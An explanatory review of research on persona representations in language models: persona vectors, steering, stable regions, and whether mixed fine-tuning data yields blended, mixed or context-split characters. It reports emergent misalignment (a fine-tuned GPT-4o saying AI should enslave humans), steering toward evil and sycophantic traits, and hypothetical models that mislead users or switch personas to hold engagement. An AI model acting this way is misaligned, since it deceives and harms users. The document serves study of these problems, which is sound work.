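# How Language Models Represent Personas, and What Mixed Training Data Does to Them

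## What a persona is in a language model, and how it is measured

In research on large language models, a persona is a set of traits, beliefs and manners that tend to appear together in a model's text, as if one character had written it. A patient, polite and cautious chatbot shows one persona, and may show another after a user asks it to talk like a pirate. A persona is distinct from the model itself, which is a fixed set of numerical weights that can produce many personas.

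The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, defines personas loosely as collections of correlated propensities. This implies that training a model to show one trait should also bring out correlated traits that nobody trained. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, define a persona more strictly, as a stable profile, with broadly coherent beliefs and values, that an observer can identify again on another occasion. Many characters don't meet this definition. For example, they argue that a model can write as Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that the concept of a persona may turn out to be imprecise, which is one reason to look for something measurable underneath it.

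### How a model comes to have a default character

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text by many authors. A model can predict text more easily if it has inferred who is writing. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes giving the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, 143 words of an article that was newer than the model. The model identified the article's author.

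A model at this stage, called a base model, has no default character. It may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are common on the web. Researchers found they could get an answer by formatting the prompt as a script with a user and an assistant, but this specified almost nothing about the assistant's character.

Post-training gives a chat model its default persona, the Assistant, which the model shows unless something shifts it to another. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern for this training. The company first trained a base model on chats that people had written, then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's answers, and used reinforcement learning to push the model towards the kind they preferred. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the Assistant as a combination of many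 character types that the model had already learned.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the new model uses W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and B is 32 columns wide (the "rank"), training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B is set to zero at first, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

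Beckmann and Butlin point out that fine-tuning can strengthen a character trait without teaching the model anything new about it. This happens if a simple LoRA adapter learns to add the same vector to the model's internal state at every token, and that vector points along a direction the model already uses for the trait.

### Activations as points in a space

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part that works only on the current token's vector. Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream. An activation is the vector in the residual stream after a given layer, for a given token. Qwen2-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation, so an answer of 200 tokens produces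 5,600 activations.

Researchers compare these vectors using basic geometry, which can be shown in two dimensions. Suppose two sarcastic answers have the activations (5, 5) and (3, 7), and two plain answers have (0, 3) and (2, 1). The sarcastic answers have a mean of (4, 6), and the plain answers have a mean of (1, 2). Subtracting the plain mean from the sarcastic mean gives (3, 4), a vector of length 5 that points from plain to sarcastic.

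Projection measures how far a point lies along such an arrow. To calculate it, one multiplies each of the point's coordinates by the matching coordinate of the arrow, adds the products and divides by the arrow's length. A new answer at (2, 6) has a projection of (2×3 + 6×4)/5 = 6. The plain mean has a projection of 2.2 and the sarcastic mean 7.2, so the new answer lies about three quarters of the way from the plain mean to the sarcastic one.

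Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the same sum of products divided by both lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. It is 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which many points differ most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. For example, four characters might have mean vectors of (3, 4), (−3, −4), (2, −1.5) and (−2, 1.5) after their common average is subtracted. Their squared distances from the centre add up to 62.5. The direction of (3, 4) accounts for 50 of that, so the first component explains 80% of the variance. When a few components explain most of the differences among hundreds of characters, researchers call the persona space low-dimensional. However,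 PCA can only find differences among the characters someone chose to include.

### Extracting a persona vector

Most later work measures single traits with a procedure that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 and that Anthropic summarised in *Persona vectors* (2025). The procedure has one model answer with a trait and without it, and compares the activations. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used the same procedure in *Neural Transparency* on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model. For a trait such as empathy, the procedure works as follows.

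1. A second language model writes five pairs of contrasting system prompts, the instructions a chat model receives before the conversation starts. One prompt asks for compassion and careful listening; its partner asks for detachment and facts only.
2. The second model also writes 40 questions that give the trait a chance to appear, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Every prompt meets every question, which makes 400 answers. Both sides answer the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels out later on.
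3. A judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. Answers to the empathetic prompts stay in if they score above 50, and answers to the cold prompts if they score below 50. This removes the cases in which the model ignored its instructions.
4. For each remaining answer, the researchers average the activations over all tokens of the response, separately at every layer. They then average over answers, once for each side.
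5. They subtract the mean without the trait from the mean with it.

In symbols, the persona vector at layer ℓ is

v(ℓ) = (1/n₊) Σ a₊(ℓ) − (1/n₋) Σ a₋(ℓ)

where a₊(ℓ) is the mean activation of one answer that shows the trait, a₋(ℓ) that of one answer that does not, and n₊ and n₋ count the answers left on each side. In the two-dimensional example this is (4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4).

The settings differ between studies. *Persona Matters* (2026) used 20 questions and required a score of at least 50 for both the trait and coherence. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) used 50 moral dilemmas to build an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B, working at layer 20 of 28 because the effects there were stable and easy to interpret.

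Researchers use steering to test whether the vector influences the trait or only correlates with it. They add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it writes. Anthropic reported that adding the "evil" vector led a model to talk about unethical acts, and that adding the sycophancy vector led it to flatter the user. Sun and Zhang measured the effect in a game where the model divides $100 between itself and a stranger. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with three times the altruism vector added.

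Subtracting the vector worked much less well. The model became slightly more selfish at first, but when more than twice the vector was subtracted, its offers in two of the games rose again. Projections were similarly lopsided, with answers under selfish instructions scoring about the same as answers under no instruction. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may have been selfish to begin with, or that altruism and selfishness may not lie on one line. If the second explanation is right, a low projection on an altruism vector indicates little altruism, but not necessarily selfishness.

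A role vector comes from the same kind of data as a persona vector, but without subtracting an opposite, since a character such as a librarian has no obvious one. Lu and colleagues gave each character five system prompts and 240 shared questions, had a judge sort the 1,200 answers by how fully the model took on the role, and averaged the activations of those that expressed it. In the example above, (4, 6) would be a role vector, which is a position in activation space, and (3, 4) would be a persona vector, which is the difference between two positions. A role vector includes everything the model's answers have in common regardless of character, so Lu and colleagues subtracted the average of all roles before running PCA on the 275 characters. Their Assistant Axis is also a difference, the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average role vector.

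### Emergent misalignment

Many experiments on persona change start from a result that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, at the time one of OpenAI's main chat models, on 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Asked for three philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humans and rule the world, in an exchange that opens Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). This is emergent misalignment: broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Owain Evans, one of the study's authors, put the rate at about 20% of answers to neutral, open-ended questions, against none for the original GPT-4o, as the news site The Decoder reported. A control model that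 saw the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment. (Beckmann and Butlin give the rate as 50%, which does not fit Evans's figure.)

The result counts as a persona change because so many traits that the model was not trained to have appear together. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI interprets this as the strengthening of a misaligned persona that the model had already learned from its pretraining text. How often the effect appears depends on the model and the grader. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), but graded more strictly than the original study, counting only malicious intent towards humans or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training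 in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) also confirms the effect in GPT-4o, but cites earlier work that found none in Qwen3-32B.

### What a stable region requires

The term "stable region" had a technical meaning before anyone applied it to personas. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in small steps along the straight line between the activations of two prompts and computed the model's output from each point. When the prompts called for different continuations, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The flat stretches on either side of the jump are the stable regions. When the prompts were close in meaning, the output changed at a steady rate. The experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters and tested the next word after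 phrases such as "The house at the end of the street was", not personas.

A stable region for a persona is a set of activations that accompany that persona's behaviour and recur across prompts, questions and turns. It has to be a region because activations shift from token to token even while the character stays the same. Beckmann and Butlin add that activations should tend to settle in this region and be hard to move out of it. To test whether a persona has a stable region, one can check whether its activations are separate from those of other personas, recur across prompts and questions, persist over the turns of a conversation, and causally affect behaviour.

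Separation means that activations from one persona lie closer to each other than to those of other personas. It is easy to show, but also easy to read too much into. In *Identity as Attractor* (2026), reworded versions of one agent's identity document clustered more tightly than documents about different agents. But reworded versions of a control agent's document also clustered, so some of the tightness comes from the texts having the same meaning. Sampling can also produce a gap. Researchers who prompt only for a pirate and a librarian may well see two clusters even if the space of personas is continuous.

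Recurrence is harder to test because the topic of a conversation also changes the activations. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) tracked the individual neurons that respond to personality instructions in Qwen and Llama models. The largest distance between two topics within one personality domain was comparable to the distance between different personality domains. Averaging over shared questions hides this spread, so a mean vector can look stable even when individual answers are far from it. The test therefore has to use questions that were not used to build the vector.

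Only the model's own turns count as evidence of persistence. In a small, preliminary experiment on Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin held the model near its Assistant persona while it wrote but did not intervene while it read the user's messages. During those messages, the projections onto the Assistant Axis were nearly the same as in a run with no intervention, where the model had drifted into another character. The axis seems to track the user while the model reads, so an average over the whole transcript would mix measurements of the user and the model.

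Steering provides the causal evidence, but measures of behaviour have to cover the model's choices as well as its tone. When Sun and Zhang added a forgiveness vector, the judge rated the model as more forgiving, but its choices in several games became less forgiving. It talked warmly about rebuilding trust while sending less money. Very strong steering also degrades the text, producing grandiose language and switches from English into Chinese, and is weak evidence about the states a model reaches without steering. A successful steering experiment doesn't show that a region exists, because a continuous space without regions would also produce a trait that grows smoothly as one adds more of the vector.

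Fine-tuning on one character has an obvious target, but it is much less clear what happens when the examples come from two. In the discussion under the Center on Long-Term Risk's post, one commenter suggested that pretrained models can already write as characters in between those in their data, and that fine-tuning may narrow a model to some subset of characters, perhaps only under prompts that resemble the training prompts. Persona vectors can help predict which traits a dataset will strengthen, but an average activation would not show whether the model has blended the two characters or kept both. If half the examples come from a character at (4, 6) and half from one at (1, 2), a mean activation of (2.5, 4) after training could come from a model that writes as one new character halfway between them, or from one that writes as the first in half its conversations and as the second in the rest.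 If the model keeps both, it is also unclear what determines which one it writes as.

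## Three things that mixed training data could produce

Fine-tuning data often come from more than one source. *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2026) describes a developer that combines an old set of chat answers from one team with a set of harmless answers from another. The two teams may have written in different characters, but every answer appears in the data as the Assistant's. Warncke and colleagues think this may be hard for a model to learn, because it has to represent uncertainty about which team's character it is writing as. They suspect the result may be "weird or conditional behavior".

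Suppose one team wrote its training data in a blunt character and the other wrote in an effusive one. Training could produce a blended persona, a single character who is moderately friendly in every conversation. It could instead produce a persona mixture, in which the model keeps both characters and chance determines which one appears. A user who asked the same question in ten new conversations would get the blunt character in some and the effusive one in others, and the character would stay the same throughout each conversation. The third possibility is a context split, in which the model keeps both characters but a cue in the prompt determines which one appears. For example, questions about code might get the blunt character and questions about grief the effusive one.

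A commenter under the post by Warncke and colleagues argues that base models are far better than any human actor at keeping many characters straight. The commenter therefore expects a model to treat the two datasets as two personas and switch between them easily, which is probably not what the developer wanted. But the outcome depends on the data as well as the model's ability. A model can only switch reliably if something in the prompt indicates which dataset applies. If both teams answered the same kinds of questions, the prompt contains no such cue, and a model that kept the characters apart would produce one or the other by chance.

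### Models of many authors

The idea that one model can contain several intact characters comes from theories of pretraining, where the data have many authors. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested this idea on an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten propositions by one author but didn't name the author. Andreas trained an LSTM, an older kind of network than the transformer, on 10,000 of these articles.

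Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal thirds in the data. A network that had blended the authors would have mixed the two sets of beliefs in most of its articles. Andreas could also identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When he set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network wrote A-type text 89% of the time.

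This is the clearest small example of a persona mixture, but the conditions were very favourable. The author types differed sharply, each article gave ten chances to recognise its author, and the network had no earlier training. Andreas says real models infer authors less cleanly, since they sometimes contradict themselves within one document. He also describes an earlier experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues (2017) trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews. Reviewers disagree with each other about products, but a single review usually takes one side. The value of one neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether the reviewer liked the product, and fixing that value controlled the tone of reviews the network generated.

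Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, express the idea as a formula. They write the distribution of a model's text as

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. If α is 1% and a user enters a prompt that is 99 times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, the weight of the bad component rises to 50%. However, one can write any distribution as a sum like this, for instance by dividing the training text by source. The formula describes what a persona mixture would do, but it isn't evidence that a model contains separate characters.

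A model can keep two sources apart only if it can recognise them. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, argue that a group of authors forms a persona when their texts share features, such as a formal style and agreement with certain facts. To test this, they trained a small transformer on arithmetic equations from four agents, where each operator had a true and a false meaning. In one dataset, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and the other two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to predict whether its next result would be true, and tested the classifier on operators it had not seen. The classifier did better with the first dataset, which had a consistently truthful group. This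 suggests that a model will separate two sources more easily if they differ in the same way on every topic.

Joshi and colleagues' evidence from a real chat model is more mixed. They used Alpaca, an early open model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Fine-tuning on true answers raised the share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. They interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning selected a truthful or untruthful persona the model already had. But on a second set of questions about misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Some of the first gain may therefore reflect patterns in TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer.

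### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the same idea to post-training. In this account, a model learns in pretraining to write as many characters, and each post-training example acts as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Training on an answer should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, which would explain emergent misalignment. The account also explains why the effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since the same answers then indicate only that the Assistant follows instructions.

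According to the persona selection model, post-training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, so chance and context can still affect which one appears. This view is compatible with mixed data producing either a persona mixture or a context split. Marks and colleagues describe an example of a context split in an appendix. Suppose a model can write as Alice, whose knowledge ends in 2025, and as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies. It could also write as Alice on most topics and as Bob when the Olympics come up. The system would then mislead its users even though neither character is lying.

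The closest example Marks and colleagues give of a blended persona is one where the blending failed. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the model represents the Assistant both as someone who says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and as someone knowledgeable, and fails to combine the two into a realistic character. They compare the model to an actor given inconsistent stage directions. If they are right, combining two characters may produce an incoherent character rather than a sensible compromise.

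Marks and colleagues also doubt that their model is complete. They consider its strictest form too strong. In that form, fine-tuning is only conditioning, so the model predicts text as before but with revised probabilities for who is writing. In one experiment, the prompt was an unfinished user message that offered the Assistant a task it likes if a coin landed heads and one it dislikes if the coin landed tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the prompt, the pretrained version of the model typically gave each side about 50%. Because the user was writing the message, revised predictions about the Assistant can't explain the result on their own. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, or that the model may have acquired preferences outside any persona.

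Another possibility they raise is a "router", a simple mechanism, learned in post-training, that selects which persona appears. If a developer trained a model to keep users engaged, the router could keep changing personas until one held the user's attention, even if no single persona had that goal. Knowing every persona in such a model would not be enough to predict its behaviour. The same is true of a context split, where one also has to know the cue.

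### A worked example

The three outcomes can look identical if we measure only averages. Suppose persona A answers yes to a type of question with probability 0.9, persona B does so with probability 0.1, and 30% of the fine-tuning conversations come from A. The average rate of yes in the data is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. A blended persona would say yes 34% of the time. A persona mixture would say yes 90% of the time in 30% of conversations and 10% of the time in the rest, which also averages 34%. A context split would have the same average if the cue for A appeared in 30% of prompts.

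The accounts predict different results when each conversation has two such questions. A blended persona answers each one independently, so it says yes to both with probability 0.34², or 11.6%. In a mixture, the same character answers both, so the probability is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 25%.

| | Yes twice | One of each | No twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended persona | 11.6% | 44.9% | 43.6% |
| Persona mixture | 25% | 18% | 57% |
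| Context split, cue for A | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Context split, cue for B | 1% | 18% | 81% |

Language models train on a loss that depends on the probability they gave to the text that actually came next. If a model gave an outcome probability p, the loss is −log₂ p bits, so unexpected outcomes cost more. When the data come from two distinct characters, pairs of answers occur at the rates in the mixture row. The extra loss for a blended persona is then

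0.25 log₂(0.25/0.1156) + 0.18 log₂(0.18/0.4488) + 0.57 log₂(0.57/0.4356) ≈ 0.26 bits per pair.

A mixture saves this amount by using the first answer to predict the second. After a yes, the probability that A is speaking rises from 30% to 0.27/0.34, or 79%, and the probability of another yes is 74%. After a no, the probability that A is speaking falls to about 5%, and the probability of a yes next is 14%. With a blended persona, the probability of a yes is 34% in both cases. Over ten answers, the blended persona's extra loss grows to about 3.7 bits.

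So training data with several answers per conversation favor a model that keeps the characters separate. With only one yes-or-no answer per conversation, the blend and the mixture have the same loss, so training favors neither. Most chat data probably favor separation, since even a single long answer contains many choices of wording and opinion that reveal its author.

If the prompt reliably reveals which character is about to answer, the lowest possible loss falls even more, from 1.59 bits per pair to 0.94. Training therefore pushes a model that can detect the cue more strongly toward splitting than toward mixing. Several experiments have planted cues in the training data to look for such splits.

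### One author or many

The persona selection model proposes that fine-tuning resembles Bayesian updating. If it does, there are two ways to calculate the result of training on 30% A, and they give very different answers.

In one case, each conversation may have a different author. The share of conversations that A wrote is unknown, and more data bring the estimate closer to the true value. If the authors are easy to recognise and all shares are equally likely initially, the estimate after n conversations, k of them from A, is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 32% after 6 out of 20 and 30.02% after 600 out of 2,000. A model trained this way would become a mixture of personas in the same proportions as its data.

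In the other, a single author wrote everything, but we don't know whether it was A or B. Each yes multiplies the odds of A over B by nine, and each no divides them by nine. Twenty examples with one answer each would contain about seven yeses and 13 noes. The six extra noes give odds of 9⁶, or 531,441 to 1, against A. A's weight therefore falls almost to zero, even though A actually wrote almost a third of the data.

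This second calculation also implies a sharp switch. At a mixing share of 50%, the yeses and noes cancel out. Just above that, 11 yeses and 9 noes favour A by 81 to 1, and with thousands of examples, a fraction of a percentage point above 50% would be enough to favour A strongly. A strong initial preference for the model's default character would hardly matter, because a surplus of four contrary answers outweighs prior odds of 1,000 to 1. The switch comes at exactly 50% only because the example is symmetrical. If B said yes half the time, the switch would come at about 58%.

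Both calculations assume that A and B are the only candidates. If the model can also write as a character who says yes 34% of the time, the single-author calculation leads to a blended persona, because seven yeses out of 20 are about 93 times as likely to come from that character as from B. Whether A disappears or merges with B could therefore depend on which characters the model learned in pretraining.

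Andreas's theory clearly belongs with the many-author calculation. The persona selection model is harder to place because it treats examples as evidence about "the Assistant", which sounds like one author, but allows for several possible Assistants after training. Experiments that vary the mixing share can help, since a steady rise in A's behaviour would favour many authors and a sudden jump would favour one.

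### Where gradient training departs from Bayesian updating

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights in small steps that reduce the loss, without calculating these probabilities. According to another comment under the post by Warncke and colleagues, this procedure is strongly suspected, but not proven, to approximate Bayesian learning.

In a very simple case, we can work out which of the two calculations training approximates. Suppose a model already contains A and B, and training can only adjust w, the weight of A. Each conversation pushes the log odds of A by an amount proportional to r − w, where r is the probability, given the text and the current weight, that A wrote that conversation. If the authors are easy to recognise, r is 1 for A's conversations and 0 for B's. When w is 50%, each of A's conversations pushes up by 0.5 and each of B's pushes down by 0.5. B has more conversations,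 so w falls until the pushes balance at 30%, which is A's share of the conversations. In the single-author calculation the pushes never balance, because each answer shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the weight is.

The training loss scores each conversation separately, so it doesn't reward the model for treating the whole dataset as the work of one author. In this simple case, gradient training should therefore produce a mixture in the same proportions as the data, and a sharp switch at 50% would need another explanation.

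Training a real model can change much more than w. Bayesian updating changes only how likely each character is, but a gradient step for A also changes weights that B uses. The post *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* compares persona selection to a betting market, in which predictors that did well in pretraining are already rich and fine-tuning moves money between them. It notes that the comparison fails because a language model has only one set of weights, and its circuits all read from and write to the same residual stream. Unlike predictors in a market, two characters in a network might therefore merge, even when keeping them separate would fit the data better.

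The order of the data also matters in gradient training, whereas a Bayesian calculation gives the same result in any order. A network that trains on A's conversations and then on B's may lose much of what it learned from A's. Warncke and colleagues mention that models trained in several different stages can seem confused afterwards, and that emergently misaligned models are typically less coherent than the models they came from.

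Finally, fine-tuning often stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers tend to represent their data as a set of independent parts. Even when the parts were not independent, the models learned this simplified version first and only later added the dimensions needed to represent the data accurately. If fine-tuning on two personas works similarly, a model could first treat a speaker's answers as independent of each other, which is how a blended persona behaves, and only later learn to separate the characters. A short training run might end before the model learns to separate them.

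### Why a midpoint is ambiguous

A researcher might look for a blended persona in the activations. Suppose, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, that A's activations centre on (4, 6) and B's on (1, 2). The researcher fine-tunes a model on data that is 30% A, enters a question, and records the activation just before the model produces its first token. The activation is (1.9, 3.2), which is 30% of the way from B to A, so it looks like a new character between the two.

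But a persona mixture could produce the same point. A model with fixed weights computes the same activation every time it receives the same prompt, apart from small rounding differences. Chance enters only when the model samples a token, so before then the activation can't be at (4, 6) in 30% of conversations and at (1, 2) in the rest. It is at the same point in all of them, and that point may encode a 30% probability of A and a 70% probability of B. Andreas similarly observes that a model generating text starts without a commitment to any set of beliefs, and that the tokens it samples gradually add information about the speaker to the context.

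The difference should appear once the model has started to answer. If the position between A and B is proportional to the probability of A, a first answer of "yes" moves the activation to about (3.4, 5.2), and a first answer of "no" moves it to about (1.1, 2.2). For a blended persona, the activation would stay near (1.9, 3.2) after either answer. In a real model, the activation also moves because "yes" and "no" are different words, so a test has to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the persona.

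Averaging can also create a midpoint, as in the earlier example. In a context split, the mean over all prompts would lie between A and B, even though the model isn't at that point for any single prompt.

### Belief states in the residual stream

Some experimental evidence suggests that an activation can encode probabilities over possible authors. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves between unseen states at random and emits a token with each move. One of their examples emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who knows how the machine works but sees only the digits has to infer which state it is in. A belief state is the set of probabilities this observer should assign to the possible states.

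The observer updates a belief state η after each token x by the rule

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table with the probability of emitting x and moving from each state to each other state, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Personas fit this as a special case, in which the hidden states are A and B and never change during a conversation. The table for "yes" then has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Starting from (0.3, 0.7), a yes gives (0.27, 0.07)/0.34, or (0.79, 0.21), the same result as before.

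With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. For one process, the correct belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations, each a list of 64 numbers, to the correct belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, although the model was trained only to predict the next token. The result held when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

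Another of their experiments is especially relevant to blended personas because it tested belief states that give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. For example, believing in a character who says yes 34% of the time and assigning a 30% probability to A both predict a yes with probability 34%, but they give different predictions for what follows. Shai and colleagues used a process with many such pairs and found that the transformer kept them distinct. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). However, the researchers could recover these distinctions only by combining the activations from all layers, and not from the final layer or any other single layer. A study that measures personas at one layer could therefore miss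 the difference between a blend and uncertainty.

Shai and colleagues suggest treating different users in the training data as separate processes, so that a model has to infer which user is writing as well as what that user is doing. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) develops this argument. If the data come from several sources that never mix within a sequence, a well-trained model necessarily improves as it reads, because the text gradually reveals the source. One of the paper's examples is a set of coins with different biases, where only the number of heads so far matters. A and B in the worked example are equivalent to two such coins.

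These transformers were tiny compared with a chat model. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens, and their experiments didn't test whether the models use the belief states to make their updates. Later work has moved towards natural language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a model learned from readable text whose hidden variable moved between eight states arranged in a ring. A linear map could recover the belief state from the residual stream, though the result was noisier than an ideal observer's belief state. For a control model that had seen the eight states just as often, but without the ring, the R² was only about 0.08 lower. Most of the result therefore came from recognising the current state, which a model would also need to do to recognise a persona.

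*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for similar triangles, and their equivalents in higher dimensions, in large pretrained models. Since a shape alone could be an artefact, it also tests whether positions between the corners help to predict the text. But nobody knows the true hidden variables behind ordinary text, so the paper can't confirm that the shapes are belief states. In a conversation, the model also has to keep track of two parties. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained transformers on exchanges between two simulated agents and found separate linear representations for each agent's hidden state. This would fit Beckmann and Butlin's finding that the Assistant Axis seems to track the user while the model reads a user's message.

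### How examples and steering shift a persona

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) applied the Bayesian view to personas in chat models. The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas that post-training suppresses: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. They asked the model to answer yes or no to whether it would make a given statement. Before the question, they gave it up to 128 examples in which the Assistant had answered as the persona would. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona at different strengths.

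They propose that examples act as evidence, while steering changes the prior, the probability of the persona before any evidence. The two effects then add up:

log odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. The constants a, b, γ and α come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. For an ideal observer who sees consistent examples, α would be zero and every example would count equally, but in the models later examples add less than earlier ones.

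Log odds translate into probabilities along an S-shaped curve, so the persona's answers should stay rare at first, increase quickly around even odds, and then level off. Steering should change the number of examples needed to reach even odds. With made-up values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, it needs four. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, and 0.97 with the number of examples needed to reach even odds. Bigelow and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

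The fit describes average behaviour better than individual responses, and it breaks down when the steering is too strong. Steering usually worked only at one or a few layers, and in Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, it had no clear effect.

If Bigelow and colleagues are right, a model steered halfway towards a psychopathic persona has a 50% probability of writing as that persona. But their measurements would also fit a model that writes as a single character who is half as psychopathic. They recorded only the probability of a single yes or no, and a 50% chance of yes could come from one ambivalent character (a blend) or from even odds between a character who would say yes and one who would say no (a mixture). Their formula also allows only for the persona or its absence, so it can't represent a character in between. To distinguish a blend from a mixture, they would have needed at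 least two answers sampled from the same conversation.

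## Maps of persona activations in open models

Predicting where a model ends up after training on two characters requires knowing how characters are arranged in its activations before that training. Lu and colleagues mapped 275 characters in three open chat models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They found that the characters differ along a few directions, with the default Assistant near one end of the main one. It is much less clear whether the characters occupy separate regions.

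### The role map

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help create the list of roles, which ranges from analysts and gamers to ghosts, oracles and hives. The 240 shared questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, invite different answers from different characters. To record the default Assistant, the researchers asked the same questions both without a system prompt and with neutral prompts such as "Respond as yourself".

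The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, counted a response as fully role-playing if the model took on the role without mentioning that it was an AI, and as somewhat role-playing if the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. The researchers discarded all other responses, then averaged the middle-layer activations separately for each group with at least ten responses. A role such as robot could therefore have two vectors, which is why the maps contain 377 to 463 vectors rather than one for each of the 275 roles.

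| Model | Role vectors | Components that explain 70% of variance among roles | Components that explain 70% of variance among traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

Even 19 components are few compared with the thousands of numbers in each activation. To test whether the components mean the same thing in different models, Lu and colleagues computed every role's cosine similarity with a component in each model, then correlated these similarities between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. This component has bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other.

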